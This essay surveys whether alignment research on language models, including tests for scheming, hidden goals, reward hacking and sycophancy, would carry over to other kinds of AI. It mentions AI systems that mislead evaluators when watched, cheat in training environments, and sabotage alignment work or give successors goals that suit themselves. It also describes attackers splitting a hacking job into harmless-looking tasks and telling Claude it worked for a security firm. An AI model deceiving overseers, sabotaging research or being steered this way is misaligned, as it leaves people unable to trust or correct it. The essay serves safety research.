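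Alexander's tree sorts AI systems by technique, which is a better reason to expect research methods to carry over to a different kind of AI than to expect findings to. If chat models' goals come from human text, a system's place on the tree may tell us little about its goals. AlphaZero and Claude, for example, both use deep learning, but their goals have almost nothing in common.

### What researchers could rerun

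The most detailed argument that methods would carry over is in *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first takeover-capable AI is not an LLM?*, a 2026 forum post. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable.) Its author counts a system as a language model if it first learns from a large amount of data about the world and then goes through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Other kinds of AI include agents that learn to pursue goals before they understand much about the world, combinations of neural networks and symbolic programs, and groups of AIs that are far more capable together than separately. The author assumes that such a system is at least as powerful as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things.

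Behavioral tests are the easiest to reuse, because they need only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers could run existing tests for dangerous abilities, scheming, and good behavior that lasts only during training. They could also use automated tools such as Petri, which tests a model for bad behavior by sending it questions. Some tests would need to be adapted first. A planner that controls a robot may not read English, so researchers would have to show it situations rather than describe them.

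Methods for looking inside a network are harder to transfer, but the author is hopeful about sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. A general AI wouldn't need most of its knowledge for any one task, so its activity should break down into components, most of which are inactive at any moment. A few active components are also easier to follow than thousands, whatever the network's design.

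Researchers have developed fixes for two problems with sparse autoencoders in language models, and these fixes might also work on a different kind of AI. The autoencoders tend to underestimate how strongly a component is active, and a general component can fail to register when a more specific one takes over its role. If different networks learn similar representations, as research on convergence suggests for some kinds of input, a tool might also translate a new system's activations into English.

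The author sees no principled reason to expect steering to transfer to a different kind of AI. It worked to some extent in Mamba and diffusion models, but these are fairly easy cases because they all learned from human text.

Training experiments may be the most valuable ones to rerun. Researchers have trained a language model to have a hidden goal and then challenged other teams to discover it. They could do the same with any system they can train. They could also put a new system in the environments Anthropic used to study cheating, let it learn to cheat, and see whether it becomes malicious in other ways. If it doesn't, they will have learned something about the new system that they couldn't have learned from chat models. Coding assistants could do much of the work of rerunning these experiments.

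### When the same test measures something else

The same post includes the caveat that a new system may generalize differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models could still produce a score for another kind of AI, but that score might reveal nothing about how the AI treats people.

Suppose researchers ask an AI whether it would accept being shut down. A chat model's answer comes from the character that also governs much of its other behavior, so it is some evidence of what the model would do. A planner with a language module might give the same answer because its world model predicts that people like to hear it, even if its cost function has no term for accepting shutdown. The competition experiment showed that even in chat models, preferences that look coherent in a questionnaire may have no effect on effort.

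When researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, the result may differ from misbehavior that arises on its own, and that difference could be larger or smaller in a new system. The new system might also be better at recognizing tests.

Researchers can check for some of these problems by giving the test to many versions of the new system, observing those versions in realistic work, and seeing whether the scores predict the behavior. This would be a fairly routine experiment with weak systems. But if a system knew it was being watched and had a reason to mislead people, its scores and its observed behavior could be misleading in the same way.

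### Language models as builders of their successors

Even if neither findings nor methods carried over, language models might help researchers develop new ones, which Grace Kind gives as a reason for hope in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025). *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that language models could talk and had learned about human values long before they were capable enough to take over. This makes them well suited to the job, because developers can question them and ask for their help. An agent trained from scratch might become dangerous before anyone could have a useful conversation with it.

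How much language models can help with research on a different kind of AI depends on their own goals. A badly misaligned model could sabotage the work or give its successor goals that suit the model rather than people. Even a model with no such plans has to try its best on work that is hard to check and admit when it hasn't succeeded, as the 2026 post on non-LLM AI notes.

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* expresses doubt that a chain of AIs, each aligning a slightly more capable successor, would work, because an error could enter at any handover and be passed on. If each of 20 handovers has an independent 95% chance of preserving the intended goals, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. This calculation assumes that no AI corrects a mistake made earlier in the chain, though a good one might.

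The author's other objection is harder to answer. Language models could speed up the development of a new kind of AI more than its alignment, because automated research works best when a program can check the results. It is easy to check whether a new design scores higher on a mathematics test but hard to check whether it has good values. The author thinks a chain of AIs has a chance only if today's language models are already generally intelligent, and gave this a probability of 5%. The author also gave an 80% probability that language models will never be able to automate even their own development. These estimates date from October 2025, before much of the recent progress in automating AI research.

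Kind has two further doubts. First, developers can skip alignment training or undo it, so some people may not use well-behaved models even if they exist. Cheaper and better-documented methods would help. Second, a system made of well-behaved parts may still behave badly. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported, attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company. Kind suggests that whoever coordinates such tasks may need to see the whole plan, and that a well-behaved language model in that role might refuse. But if a new kind of AI coordinated the work, language models could unwittingly help it by doing small tasks that looked harmless.

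Some people think that if language models are easier to align than the alternatives, it would be safer for them to reach superintelligence first. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* gives an example in which making language models more capable reduces the overall risk more than safety research on them does. The example treats the two kinds of AI as competitors in a race. But more capable language models could help people discover the other kind sooner, in which case getting there first might only delay the danger briefly.

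### Preparing before the design exists

Byrnes thinks alignment researchers should start work on brain-like AGI now, so that they know how to give it good motives before other researchers discover the algorithm that would let it learn as people do. Few people pay attention to a new approach until it outperforms language models, but once it does, companies could quickly switch their existing chips, software and engineers to it. He thinks dangerous AI might follow only a couple of years later, or immediately. Some alignment problems could take longer than that to solve, even with experiments.

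He therefore recommends studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he suggests are the source of human drives, more than the cortex, where he thinks most learning takes place. He believes fully understanding the cortex would bring AGI closer without showing anyone how to make it kind.

Researchers can't test a solution on a system that doesn't exist, and they may prepare for one that is never built. This is less of a problem for reward functions than for tools that read a network's internal activity, because researchers can try a proposed reward function in small agents and see what the agents learn to pursue. But the failures Byrnes fears most require an agent that can plan around its developers. Tests in small agents could reveal that a reward function is bad, but not that it would be safe in an agent with that ability.
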